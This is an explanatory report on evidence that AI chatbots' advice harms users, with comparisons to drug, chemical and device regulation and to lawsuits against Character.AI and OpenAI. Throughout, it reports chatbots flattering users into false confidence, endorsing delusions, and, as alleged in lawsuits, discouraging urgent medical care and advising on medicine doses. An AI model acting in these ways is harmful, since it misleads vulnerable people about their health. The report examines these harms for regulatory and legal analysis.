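The same persuasive ability can help chatbots correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than that of the open conversation in their own study.

Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared chatbots with a source of advice that people already use. They took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and set the most popular human replies beside answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The judges had experience of giving advice, for example as teachers, fitness coaches or counsellors, and did not know who had written each answer. They ranked both models above the top human reply, and the lead grew when they considered long-term benefit. The study excluded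 anyone in crisis, and it measured how good the advice looked to other people, not what happened to people who took it. Its rankings are still better evidence than users' own ratings, because any flattery in the answers was directed at the user rather than the judges.

Most evidence that AI benefits health comes from specialised products. Reiter describes a trial in which 100 patients used a Google system before a clinic appointment while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a session, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected a small error. By the rule of three, the true rate of stopped sessions could still be as high as 3%. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions early meta-analyses that found potential for chatbots as clinical tools in mental health. Some trials test apps designed for the purpose. *AI for Proactive Mental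 Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of one such app, Flourish, which aims to improve well-being, in the United States. Results from such apps may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no therapeutic plan and will talk for as long as the user likes.

Whether an answer helps or harms depends on what it replaces. Reiter thinks that people who switch from TikTok to ChatGPT for health information are probably safer, since anyone can post anything on TikTok, while engineers can at least try to make a chatbot accurate. That comparison doesn't apply to someone who would otherwise have seen a good doctor. Suppose 10% of people who ask a chatbot make a bad decision, compared with 15% of those who search the web and 5% of those who see a doctor. Suppose also that, of 1,000 chatbot users, 800 would otherwise have searched the web and 200 would have seen a doctor.

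| | Bad decisions without the chatbot | Bad decisions with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 who would have searched the web | 120 | 80 | −40 |
| 200 who would have seen a doctor | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| All 1,000 | 130 | 100 | −30 |

The chatbot prevents 30 bad decisions overall but doubles the number among people who used it instead of seeing a doctor. Reports of harm would come from the 100 people who decided badly with its help, while nobody would report the bad decisions it prevented.

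The experiments compared chatbots with different alternatives. Bean and colleagues compared the chatbot with whatever people had at home, and it did no better. Kumar and colleagues compared it with the best of Reddit, and it did better. The patients in Sichuan all saw a doctor anyway, for about nine minutes, so the chatbot supplemented that visit. Most Americans who use AI for health likewise say they use it to supplement a doctor's care. None of the experiments covers people who would otherwise have asked nobody. Even mediocre advice might be a large improvement for them, or it might be the reason they never see a doctor.

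### Which harms are shown, suspected or unmeasured

Of the harms discussed here, the effect of flattery has the strongest evidence. A sycophantic chatbot makes people surer that they were right and less inclined to make amends, though researchers have so far measured this by ratings, not by whether people lose friends. Experiments have also shown that chatbots can change political opinions and medical care, but either change could be for the better. Nobody appears to have shown yet that AI advice raises the rate of any illness, injury or death.

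There are reasonable grounds to suspect that chatbots harm people with serious mental illness. Clinicians and families in several countries have described chatbots endorsing delusions, some chat logs confirm it, and the experiments on flattery suggest how it could happen. By the standards of drug safety, this is a signal. Østergaard goes further and argues that doctors now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. This seems sensible as advice to patients, because they lose little by being cautious, but it doesn't establish whether chatbots worsen one case in ten or one in ten thousand.

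The evidence for subtler psychological harms is weaker. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how mental health risks build up over days or weeks of chatbot use, lists compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as possible harms. Surveys have linked heavy use with poor mental health, but people may also turn to chatbots because they are already lonely or sleepless. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish this from harm caused by chatbots.

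Almost all other harms are unmeasured, including delays in seeing a doctor, mistakes with medicines, debts, bad investments, and lawsuits that people should have settled. Careers and personal finance made up 37% of the requests for guidance that Anthropic counted, yet research on harm has concentrated on mental health. This is probably partly because a delusion about a chatbot gives doctors a reason to suspect the chatbot. If a man puts off seeing a doctor after a chatbot has reassured him, his symptoms won't reveal that he used one, and his doctor is unlikely to ask.

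## How much evidence regulators need, and who must supply it

A signal, such as the accounts of chatbots endorsing delusions, may justify some actions but not others. Each decision about a drug has its own evidentiary threshold, the strength of evidence required to make that decision, and the law also determines who must supply the evidence. There is often no good evidence either way about diffuse harms, and then the side with the burden of proof loses.

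### Six decisions about a drug

These are the main American thresholds.

| Decision | Legal test | Who must supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a drug | "Substantial evidence" that it works, and tests showing that it is safe | The company |
| Report an adverse event | None: companies report events "whether or not considered drug related" | The company |
| Add a warning | "Reasonable evidence of a causal association" | The company, or the FDA if it orders the change |
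| Suspend sales at once | An "imminent hazard to the public health" | The government |
| Withdraw approval | New evidence shows that the drug is "not shown to be safe" | The FDA first, then the company |
| Award damages | The drug more likely than not caused this person's injury | The injured person |

The law defines substantial evidence as well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works. For decades the FDA usually wanted two such trials. By the usual test of significance, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one trial with other supporting evidence. Safety has no equivalent formula. The FDA weighs the known risks against the benefit, so it approves cancer drugs with side effects that would be unacceptable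 in a headache pill.

After approval, much weaker evidence is enough to require a warning. A company must warn of a serious hazard before anyone has definitely established that the drug causes it, and the evidence need not be statistically significant. In 2011 the Supreme Court heard a case about Zicam, a cold remedy whose maker, Matrixx, hadn't told investors that doctors were reporting patients who had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so didn't matter. The justices unanimously disagreed, partly because the FDA acts on evidence that isn't statistically significant.

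Only the US health secretary can suspend a drug without first offering the company a hearing. A secretary first did so in 1977, to stop sales of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. The ordinary test for withdrawing approval is whether evidence "shows that such drug is not shown to be safe", so the FDA does not have to prove that a drug is dangerous. It must produce enough new evidence to raise a serious doubt about the drug's safety, and the company must then resolve that doubt. Regulators have often removed drugs on case reports alone.

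### Proving that a drug caused one person's injury

An injured person who sues has a harder task. In an American court, the claimant must usually show that the drug can cause this kind of injury and that it more likely than not caused this particular one. For the second requirement, some courts have demanded evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk, because otherwise any given injury probably had another cause. A federal appeals court applied this rule in 1995 to families who blamed their children's limb defects on Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug. No good study had found such an increase, and most experts now think Bendectin was safe.

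The same reasoning can defeat claims about a drug that did cause harm. A Texas jury awarded $32 million to the family of Leonel Garza, a 71-year-old with heart disease who died of a heart attack after taking rofecoxib for less than a month. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the award in 2011. It required at least two sound studies in which the risk more than doubled for people in circumstances like Garza's, and the family did not have them. The relative risk in APPROVe, the trial that ended rofecoxib's sales, was about 1.9.

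Under a strict doubling rule, a company whose drug has a relative risk of 1.9 owes nothing, but at 2.1 it owes damages to every user who had a heart attack. That includes the 48% who would have had one anyway, so the company pays for nearly twice the harm it did. The rule also applies an average to everybody, when a drug may be far more dangerous to some patients than to others. Courts elsewhere have let experts argue from a patient's own history, and Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims over rofecoxib. But for the imaginary product with a relative risk of 1.02, no plausible amount of personal history would help, and all 280 families would probably lose.

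Judges have occasionally shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers. Women with cancer caused by DES often couldn't find out which of some 200 companies had made the pills their mothers took. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed one of them, Judith Sindell, to sue several of the makers together. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. This approach worked because the cancer was rare enough to leave little doubt that DES had caused it. It would not help someone who can name the maker but can't show that the product caused the injury.

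### Choosing between two errors

A regulator who acts on weak evidence will sometimes restrict a harmless product, and one who waits for strong evidence will sometimes leave a harmful product on sale. A regulator can use a simple calculation to choose between these risks. Let p be the probability that the product is harmful, L the loss from leaving a harmful product on sale, and C the loss from restricting a harmless one.

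Expected loss from leaving the product alone = p × L

Expected loss from restricting it = (1 − p) × C

Restriction is better when the first is larger, which works out as:

p > C / (C + L)

If the two losses are equal, the regulator should restrict the product when it is more likely than not to be harmful, which is the standard courts use for damages. If L is nine times C, the threshold falls to 10%, so the regulator should restrict some products that are probably harmless.

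The same method explains why a warning needs less evidence than a withdrawal. Suppose that leaving a harmful drug on the market does 90 units of harm and withdrawing a harmless one does 10. A warning would prevent half the harm from a harmful drug, or 45 units, but would do 1 unit of harm if the drug were harmless, because a few patients would needlessly avoid it. Warning is then better than doing nothing once p, the probability that the drug is harmful, passes 1 / (1 + 45), or about 2%. Withdrawal would prevent another 45 units of harm if the drug were harmful but do another 9 if it were harmless, so it becomes better than a warning once p passes 9 / (9 + 45), or about 17%.

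The main objection is that people dispute all three quantities. A drug company may estimate L at twice C, which gives a threshold of 33%, while a patients' group estimates it at 19 times C, which gives 5%. If the evidence puts p at 15%, both can apply the formula correctly and reach opposite conclusions. They will probably disagree about p as well, as experts did over whether rofecoxib or naproxen explained the heart attacks in VIGOR. The losses also fall on different people, and the formula adds them up regardless of who bears them. The range of defensible figures would be even wider for AI advice, since C includes whatever good the advice does for people who would otherwise have asked nobody.

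The formula also leaves out the option of gathering more evidence before deciding. This is often the best choice, but a small study may barely change p. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new drug is as harmful as the imaginary painkiller, which raises yearly heart attacks from 5 to 7 per 1,000, and an 80% chance that it is harmless. A one-year trial with 3,000 people in each group then finds no significant increase in heart attacks. A drug that harmful would pass this trial about 83% of the time, so the probability that the new drug is harmful falls only from 20% to just under 18%.

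This trial leaves the drug on sale if the regulator must prove harm, but should keep it off the market if the company must prove safety. A few industries have operated under both arrangements with very similar products.

### Industrial chemicals in America and Europe

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 initially let the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in commerce stay on the market without requiring tests. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical and hand over any safety data it already had. If the EPA did nothing, production could begin. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, but it required companies to do tests.

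To order tests, the EPA usually had to show either that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that many people were exposed to it. The first was hard to show without tests, and over about three decades the agency required testing of only around 200 of the original chemicals. To ban a chemical, it had to show that the risk was unreasonable and then choose the "least burdensome" rule that would control it.

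In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA tried to ban nearly all products containing asbestos. The science was well established. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer so rare in people who have not breathed the fibres that doctors can usually tell what caused it. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but held that the EPA hadn't properly considered milder rules or the risks of substitutes. They also objected that banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years.

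The judges' arithmetic was defensible, since the cost per life saved was very high for some of these products. But they required the EPA to justify a ban product by product, against every milder alternative. The agency did not try again to ban an existing chemical under this power until Congress changed the law. If it could not meet the standard for asbestos, it had little hope of meeting it for a chemical that caused a few more cases of a common cancer.

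Congress amended the law in 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical before production starts, so companies can no longer go ahead just because the agency hasn't objected. It can order tests without first finding a risk. It must also review existing chemicals in order of priority and judge whether each poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost. It considers cost only when choosing how to control the risk. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, 33 years after its defeat in court.

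The European Union went further in 2006 with a regulation called REACH, whose principle is "no data, no market". Anybody who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year, old or new, must register it with information about its hazards. REACH requires more tests at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is a crude measure of exposure, but it makes sense to demand more evidence about a product that reaches more people, because a small added risk then harms more of them.

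REACH divides the burden of proof between companies and the authorities. For certain substances of very high concern, a company must get permission for each use by showing either that it adequately controls the risk or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict any other substance, the authorities must show that the risk is unacceptable. Officials have found many registration files incomplete, but a company can generally keep selling while it and the officials argue about its file.

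### Intended use and American device law

Under current American law, AI advice is treated more like an industrial chemical in 1976 than like a drug. Companies may offer it to the public without supplying any evidence, and others have to show that it causes harm. The main exception would be a chatbot that legally counts as a medical device.

A product is a device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress created an exemption for software that gives recommendations to health professionals who can check the reasons for themselves. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version published three weeks earlier, explains which software qualifies. It adds that software which gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers does "meet the definition of a device". So a program that recommends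 an antibiotic may need no review if it advises a doctor, but is legally a device if it advises a patient directly.

In practice the FDA leaves many products alone, even though this rule sounds as if it would cover ChatGPT. The same document, which is nonbinding, says the agency doesn't currently intend to enforce the requirements for some kinds of patient software. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also nonbinding and issued on January 6, describes a group of low-risk products that the agency does not intend even to examine. This exemption covers an app that claims to help people manage stress, or live well with anxiety as part of a healthy lifestyle, but not one that claims to treat an anxiety disorder. It also excludes products whose functions include guidance on treatment or references to specific diseases, both of which general-purpose chatbots routinely produce.

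The argument over a general-purpose chatbot is therefore about what its maker intends. When OpenAI launched a health version of ChatGPT in January 2026, it described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that this disclaimer should not settle the matter. FDA rules let the agency infer intent from any relevant source, including a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms, and it has built a product that answers those questions.

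This reading of the rules is plausible, but Martin and Peile are less convincing when they say that the FDA should be "obligated" to act. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an FDA decision not to act against a product. The agency would have to choose to bring a case and then persuade a court that OpenAI intended a medical use despite saying otherwise. The burden would pass to OpenAI only after that, and the company would have to give what device law calls "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness.

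No company has yet done this for a chatbot. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the American market used generative AI, which composes text or images, in a regulated way. The health chatbots that people use are on sale because the law does not class them as medical devices.

### What the FDA might require of a mental-health chatbot

In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. *The AI Chatbot Is In* (Lenz, 2025), an account published by a law firm that specialises in FDA matters, reports that agency speakers proposed randomised, double-blind trials with a placebo, because people with psychiatric disorders often improve on a placebo. The speakers also suggested that companies submit a plan for monitoring the device and another listing changes they might later make to the software.

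The committee discussed making such devices prescription-only and placing them in Class III, the strictest class. Class III devices require premarket approval, the closest equivalent in device law to drug approval. Members were uneasy about selling the devices directly to the public, who would diagnose themselves. They felt strongly that a clinician should be available to step in during an emergency and to notice adverse events. Lenz writes that they were so concerned about devices for children that "they did not know what to say".

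All this concerned products whose makers would openly offer them as treatment. It does not cover someone who tells ordinary ChatGPT about their depression, however similar the conversation is. A strict rule for declared treatments might therefore give companies a reason not to call their products treatments.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It suggests assessing a device's competence roughly as medical schools assess a trainee's, first with standard tests and then by confirming its performance in clinical use. It also considers how closely to monitor devices after release, depending on their risk. The paper is neither new policy nor guidance, according to MedTech Dive. The agency asked for comments by October 19. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that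 groups representing hospitals and doctors addressed the burden of proof in their responses, arguing that technology companies should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

### State laws on chatbots and therapy

American states have been quicker to pass laws. Martin and Peile count more than 200 statutes across 48 states, most of them narrow and concerned with transparency, consumer protection or child safety. They note that a December 2025 presidential order authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too onerous.

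Illinois passed one of the strictest laws on AI therapy in August 2025. It requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public, and a company that offers AI therapy faces a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The state has to prove only that the company offered therapy, not that anyone was harmed. The law is stricter than drug law in one respect, because a company can't get permission by proving that its product works. Like the FDA's rules, though, it depends on what counts as therapy, and it may well not cover a general-purpose chatbot that answers a sad message.

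Utah took a milder approach in 2025. It requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A company accused of letting its chatbot practise therapy without a licence can defend itself by showing that it had filed a written policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe, among other things, how the company tests the chatbot and involves licensed therapists. This gives companies a reason to produce evidence without requiring them to get the chatbot approved.

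New York and California both regulate "companion" chatbots, and their definitions may be broad enough to include some general-purpose chatbots. Operators in both states must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. In California, a person who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators there must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Like OpenAI's percentages, these counts would measure users' distress rather than harm caused by chatbots.

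### European device law

European law also begins with the maker's purpose. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a wooden stick, which is a food accessory when it is meant to hold an ice lolly and a medical device when its maker intends doctors to press down tongues with it. The paper also examines how EU rules would apply to a chatbot for stroke survivors. The chatbot would probably escape regulation if it gave general information about strokes, but regulators might well treat it as a device if it used a patient's own details to suggest what to do.

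Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if a mistake could cause a serious decline in health, and in Class III if a mistake could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes the maker must supply clinical evidence, and an independent organisation called a notified body must review it. Makers of the lowest-risk devices certify their own products. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, general-purpose chatbots fall outside this system because they have no intended medical purpose. They also cite a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots, 59% of which were passed off as medical experts, with names such as "Doctor" or "Therapist". As of September 2024, regulators in Europe, the United States and Australia had approved none of them.

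The EU has made it easier to sue. A directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and medically recognised psychological harm as damage. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But if the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that it is at least likely, the court can presume it unless the company proves otherwise. That should help in a case like Garza's, where the dispute was over a relative risk close to 2. It would help little at a relative risk of 1.02, because no individual could show that the link was likely in their own case.

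### Who must report an AI incident

Drug companies must report serious events without first deciding whether the drug was responsible, but almost all the newer duties on AI companies require somebody to decide first whether the AI was responsible.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law | A serious and unexpected adverse event, whatever its cause | 15 days |
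| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A death or other serious harm that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident, including a death to which the model led indirectly | "Without undue delay" |
| California, large AI developers | A short list of critical incidents, mostly connected with catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
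| New York, from January 2027 | A similar list | 72 hours |

The EU's AI Act classes a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if a notified body must review it. It classes most ordinary chatbots as limited-risk, and their providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI. The reporting duty for high-risk systems therefore does not cover most AI advice. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

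The duty on general-purpose models is more relevant. It covers the largest models, including those behind the best-known chatbots, and a serious incident can be a single death or serious harm to one person's health. If a European family showed OpenAI a conversation in which ChatGPT had talked their son out of going to hospital, and he had then died, the company would have good reason to think it must report the death. But a company can report only the cases it learns about and connects with its model, so the duty will probably produce case reports of striking events and miss almost all diffuse harms.

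California's law of September 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower. Its list includes the theft of a model, or a developer's loss of control over one, if it leads to injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These risks are limited to dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. Bad medical advice is not on the list, regardless of how many people die from it. Even if it were, 280 deaths spread over a year would not count as a single incident. New York's law, the RAISE Act, follows California's closely. Both laws reasonably address a different problem, but they leave the United States with no duty on chatbot makers comparable to the one on drug companies.

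### The Garcia case

Lawsuits are the other way evidence about chatbots might emerge. An app company's review of court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), reports that as of October 25, 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

The most important ruling so far came in a suit against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. The app offers company rather than advice, but it raises some of the same legal questions. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the constitutional right to free speech barred all of her claims and that the app was not a "product" under product-liability law.

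On May 20, 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim, so she made no finding about what caused the boy's death. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that point. Whether it is speech would also affect any law requiring approval before release. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

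The distinction could matter a good deal for AI advice. A missing age check is plainly a product defect, but a chatbot's statement that chest pain is probably indigestion looks more like an idea or expression. American courts have usually refused to hold publishers liable for mistaken advice in books. A claimant might answer that the defect lies in how the company trained the model, for example by rewarding flattery. Judge Conway's ruling does not settle which description is right.

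The case never went to trial. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and the plaintiffs permanently dismissed the suit on October 15. Moen notes that the court record does not include the terms. Three other families' suits against the company ended in much the same way. At trial, Garcia would have had to prove that the app was defective or the company was negligent, and that the defect or negligence caused her son's death.

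Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 and is seeking to sell all or most of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against a company, and people with claims must compete with its other creditors. Most makers of DES still existed when daughters of women who had taken the drug sued two decades later, but someone who discovers in 2040 that a chatbot harmed them may find no company left to pay damages.

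### Suits over medical advice

Several people have sued OpenAI over health advice. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he told GPT-4o about odd twinges in his body and a tender groin hours before the emergency. It allegedly replied that the tenderness was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his existing gut and pelvic trouble and was "not something dangerous". He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals.

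David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. In a third suit, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

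In each case the person suing bears the burden of proof. If a court agreed that answering such questions amounts to practising medicine, the claimant might not need to prove that OpenAI was careless, but would still need to prove that ChatGPT's answers caused harm. ChatGPT did not cause Winters's blood clot, so he must convince a jury that a better answer would have sent him to hospital sooner and that earlier treatment would have spared him some of the injury. OpenAI's lawyers could point out that people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine as prescribed, and that someone starting psychiatric drugs without a doctor may already be unwell.

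Unlike Garza's family, these claimants may have a record of the conversation. If the record includes what the user planned to do next, a jury might find that the advice more likely than not caused the injury, without any study of relative risk. This works only when the advice is clearly bad and somebody later thinks to check it. If slightly too much reassurance leads one user in 10,000 to wait a week longer, the individual conversations may not look wrong enough to sue over.

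### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have an easier burden in one respect, because they can sue over what a company told the public. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice, helped some plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The suit combines consumer-protection claims with product liability and other injury claims (State AG Report, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

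On October 14 a group of other states filed their own consumer-protection suits. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that at least eight states are suing, including Arizona, Idaho and West Virginia. They too allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that it encouraged paranoia and suicide, and that OpenAI misled people into believing it had tested ChatGPT adequately. All the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. OpenAI says it has built safeguards for children, will keep improving them, and wants rules for the whole industry. No court has ruled on these claims either.

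Under most consumer-protection laws, a state must prove that a company's statements or practices were deceptive or unfair, but it usually doesn't have to show that they injured any particular person. Suppose OpenAI's own tests had found that a model often gave dangerous answers while the company advertised it as safe. A state could win on those documents alone, without tracing any death to the chatbot. This makes consumer-protection law better suited to diffuse harms than an injury suit is. But the state would have proved only that the company misdescribed its product. If a company promised very little and disclosed its test results, its chatbot's advice could raise the rate of some common misfortune without deceiving anyone. The state would then have to argue that the product was unfair, which generally means showing that it does substantial harm.

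## How long regulators take to act, and what delay costs

People keep using a harmful product while others gather the evidence to act against it. Rofecoxib was on sale in the United States for 64 months, and Graham and colleagues' estimate works out to between 1,400 and 2,200 additional cases of serious heart disease a month. Keeping a useful drug off the market also leads to deaths, though nobody can identify the people who die for lack of it. An AI company can withdraw a product much faster than a drug company can, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew one within days.

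### Four stages of delay

A harm can persist for quite different reasons, depending on how far people have got in dealing with it.

1. From launch to the first report. Somebody has to connect the harm with the drug. With DES and cancer this took about two decades, because the daughters first had to grow up.
2. From the first report to an accepted signal. A regulator or the company must decide that the report deserves investigation. Grünenthal brushed off complaints of nerve damage from thalidomide for about two years.
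3. From the signal to action. With rofecoxib, 22 months passed between the VIGOR results and a heart warning on the label.
4. From action to changed use. Doctors and patients have to do something different, and they may not.

The heartburn drug cisapride shows how long the fourth stage can last. It could fatally disturb the heart's rhythm, and in June 1998 the FDA and the manufacturer warned doctors not to give it to people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. Walter Smalley and colleagues checked prescriptions at three sites and found that, in the year before the warning, 26%, 30% and 60% of users should not have had the drug by the new standard. In the year after, the figures were 24%, 28% and 58%. Sales stopped in 2000.

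### 462 withdrawn medicines

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) is the fullest study of these delays. The researchers searched for every prescription medicine that a company or regulator had withdrawn anywhere because of a suspected adverse reaction. Nearly all the withdrawals they found took place between 1953 and 2013. For each medicine, they found the years of launch, the first published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country. They therefore measured the first stage separately and the second and third together, but not the fourth.

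| Median delay in years (middle half of drugs in brackets) | All 462 | 286 launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 (2 to 20) | 4 (1 to 10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1 to 15) | 3 (0 to 8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6 to 34) | 10 (3 to 19) |

The first two medians in each column don't add up to the third, because the drug in the middle of one ranking is usually not in the middle of another. A list of three invented drugs can produce the same figures as the full list.

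| | Launch to report | Report to withdrawal | Launch to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Drug B | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Drug C | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Median | 8 | 6 | 18 |

Newer drugs have shorter delays partly because the list leaves out any drug withdrawn after it was compiled. A drug launched in 2005 could appear on the list only if it was withdrawn within about eight years. If doctors discover in 2030 that another drug from 2005 is dangerous, its 25-year delay will raise the median for its generation.

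First reports have come sooner after launch over the decades, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute mostly to better monitoring. However, drugs with quick first reports did not leave the market any sooner after those reports than drugs with slow ones. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators had trouble judging whether the drug was the cause, and acted inconsistently once they had judged. But from 1985, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole list. The second figure can't be quite right if the median is 6 years. Collecting reports faster shortens only the time from launch to first report. The argument over whether naproxen explained the heart attacks in VIGOR would have lasted as long if the trial had finished a year earlier.

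### The evidence behind the withdrawals

For 330 of the 462 medicines (71%), the best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports. This category formally also includes case-control studies. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 33 withdrawals. The share based on case reports has fallen from 85% of withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to about 60% of those launched in the 1990s (27 of 45, though the paper prints 64%) and 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008. The last figure covers only 26 drugs.

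This is roughly what one would expect if regulators mostly find distinctive harms. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal.

Regulators did not always act quickly even after deaths were reported. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) covers 95 medicines withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn from a market within a year of the first reported death, but 38 took more than two years. The average delay was 4 years for deaths at normal doses and 13 years for deaths from overdoses, perhaps because officials blamed the patient rather than the drug. A drug withdrawn in one country often stayed on sale in others. The first death linked to the painkiller metamizole was reported in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it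 again in 1999.

For slimming drugs, *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) gives a median time to first report of 5.5 years for heart damage and 15 years for abuse or dependence. Withdrawal then took another six months for heart damage and 7 years for dependence. Patients who depend on a drug keep seeking it and may not complain. But the comparison covers only about 20 drugs, and most of those that caused dependence were older, so the era probably explains some of the gap. Heart damage could also go unnoticed for a long time. Benfluorex went on sale in 1976, reports of damaged heart valves began in 2003, and European regulators withdrew it in 2009. Researchers have attributed at least 1,300 deaths in France to it.

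These studies can't show how often regulators wrongly failed to act, because they include only drugs that somebody acted against. To measure that, researchers would have to start with all approved drugs and independently find out which were harmful enough to remove. Onakpoya and colleagues note that the FDA has withdrawn fewer than 2% of the drugs it approved between 1950 and 2011, and take this as a sign that regulators have worked hard to keep harmful drugs off the market. But the percentage would also be low if regulators had missed most of the diffuse harms. For example, these studies would leave out a sleeping pill that has been causing a few extra car crashes since 1975 if nobody has acted against it, even though the delay is already over fifty years.

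### The drug lag

After 1962, American doctors began to notice that British doctors could prescribe drugs that they could not. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, popularised the term "drug lag" for this. By his count, 77 of the new drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971 were available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. He estimated that practolol, one of the British drugs, could save 10,000 Americans a year by preventing deaths after a heart attack.

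Practolol was an awkward example for Wardell to use because it scarred the eyes or the lining of the abdomen in some patients, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. But Wardell was right about the type of drug, since related beta-blockers without this defect did reduce deaths after heart attacks. The FDA approved the first for that purpose in 1981. The agency's caution spared Americans the injuries from practolol, but presumably a much larger number died because of the delay.

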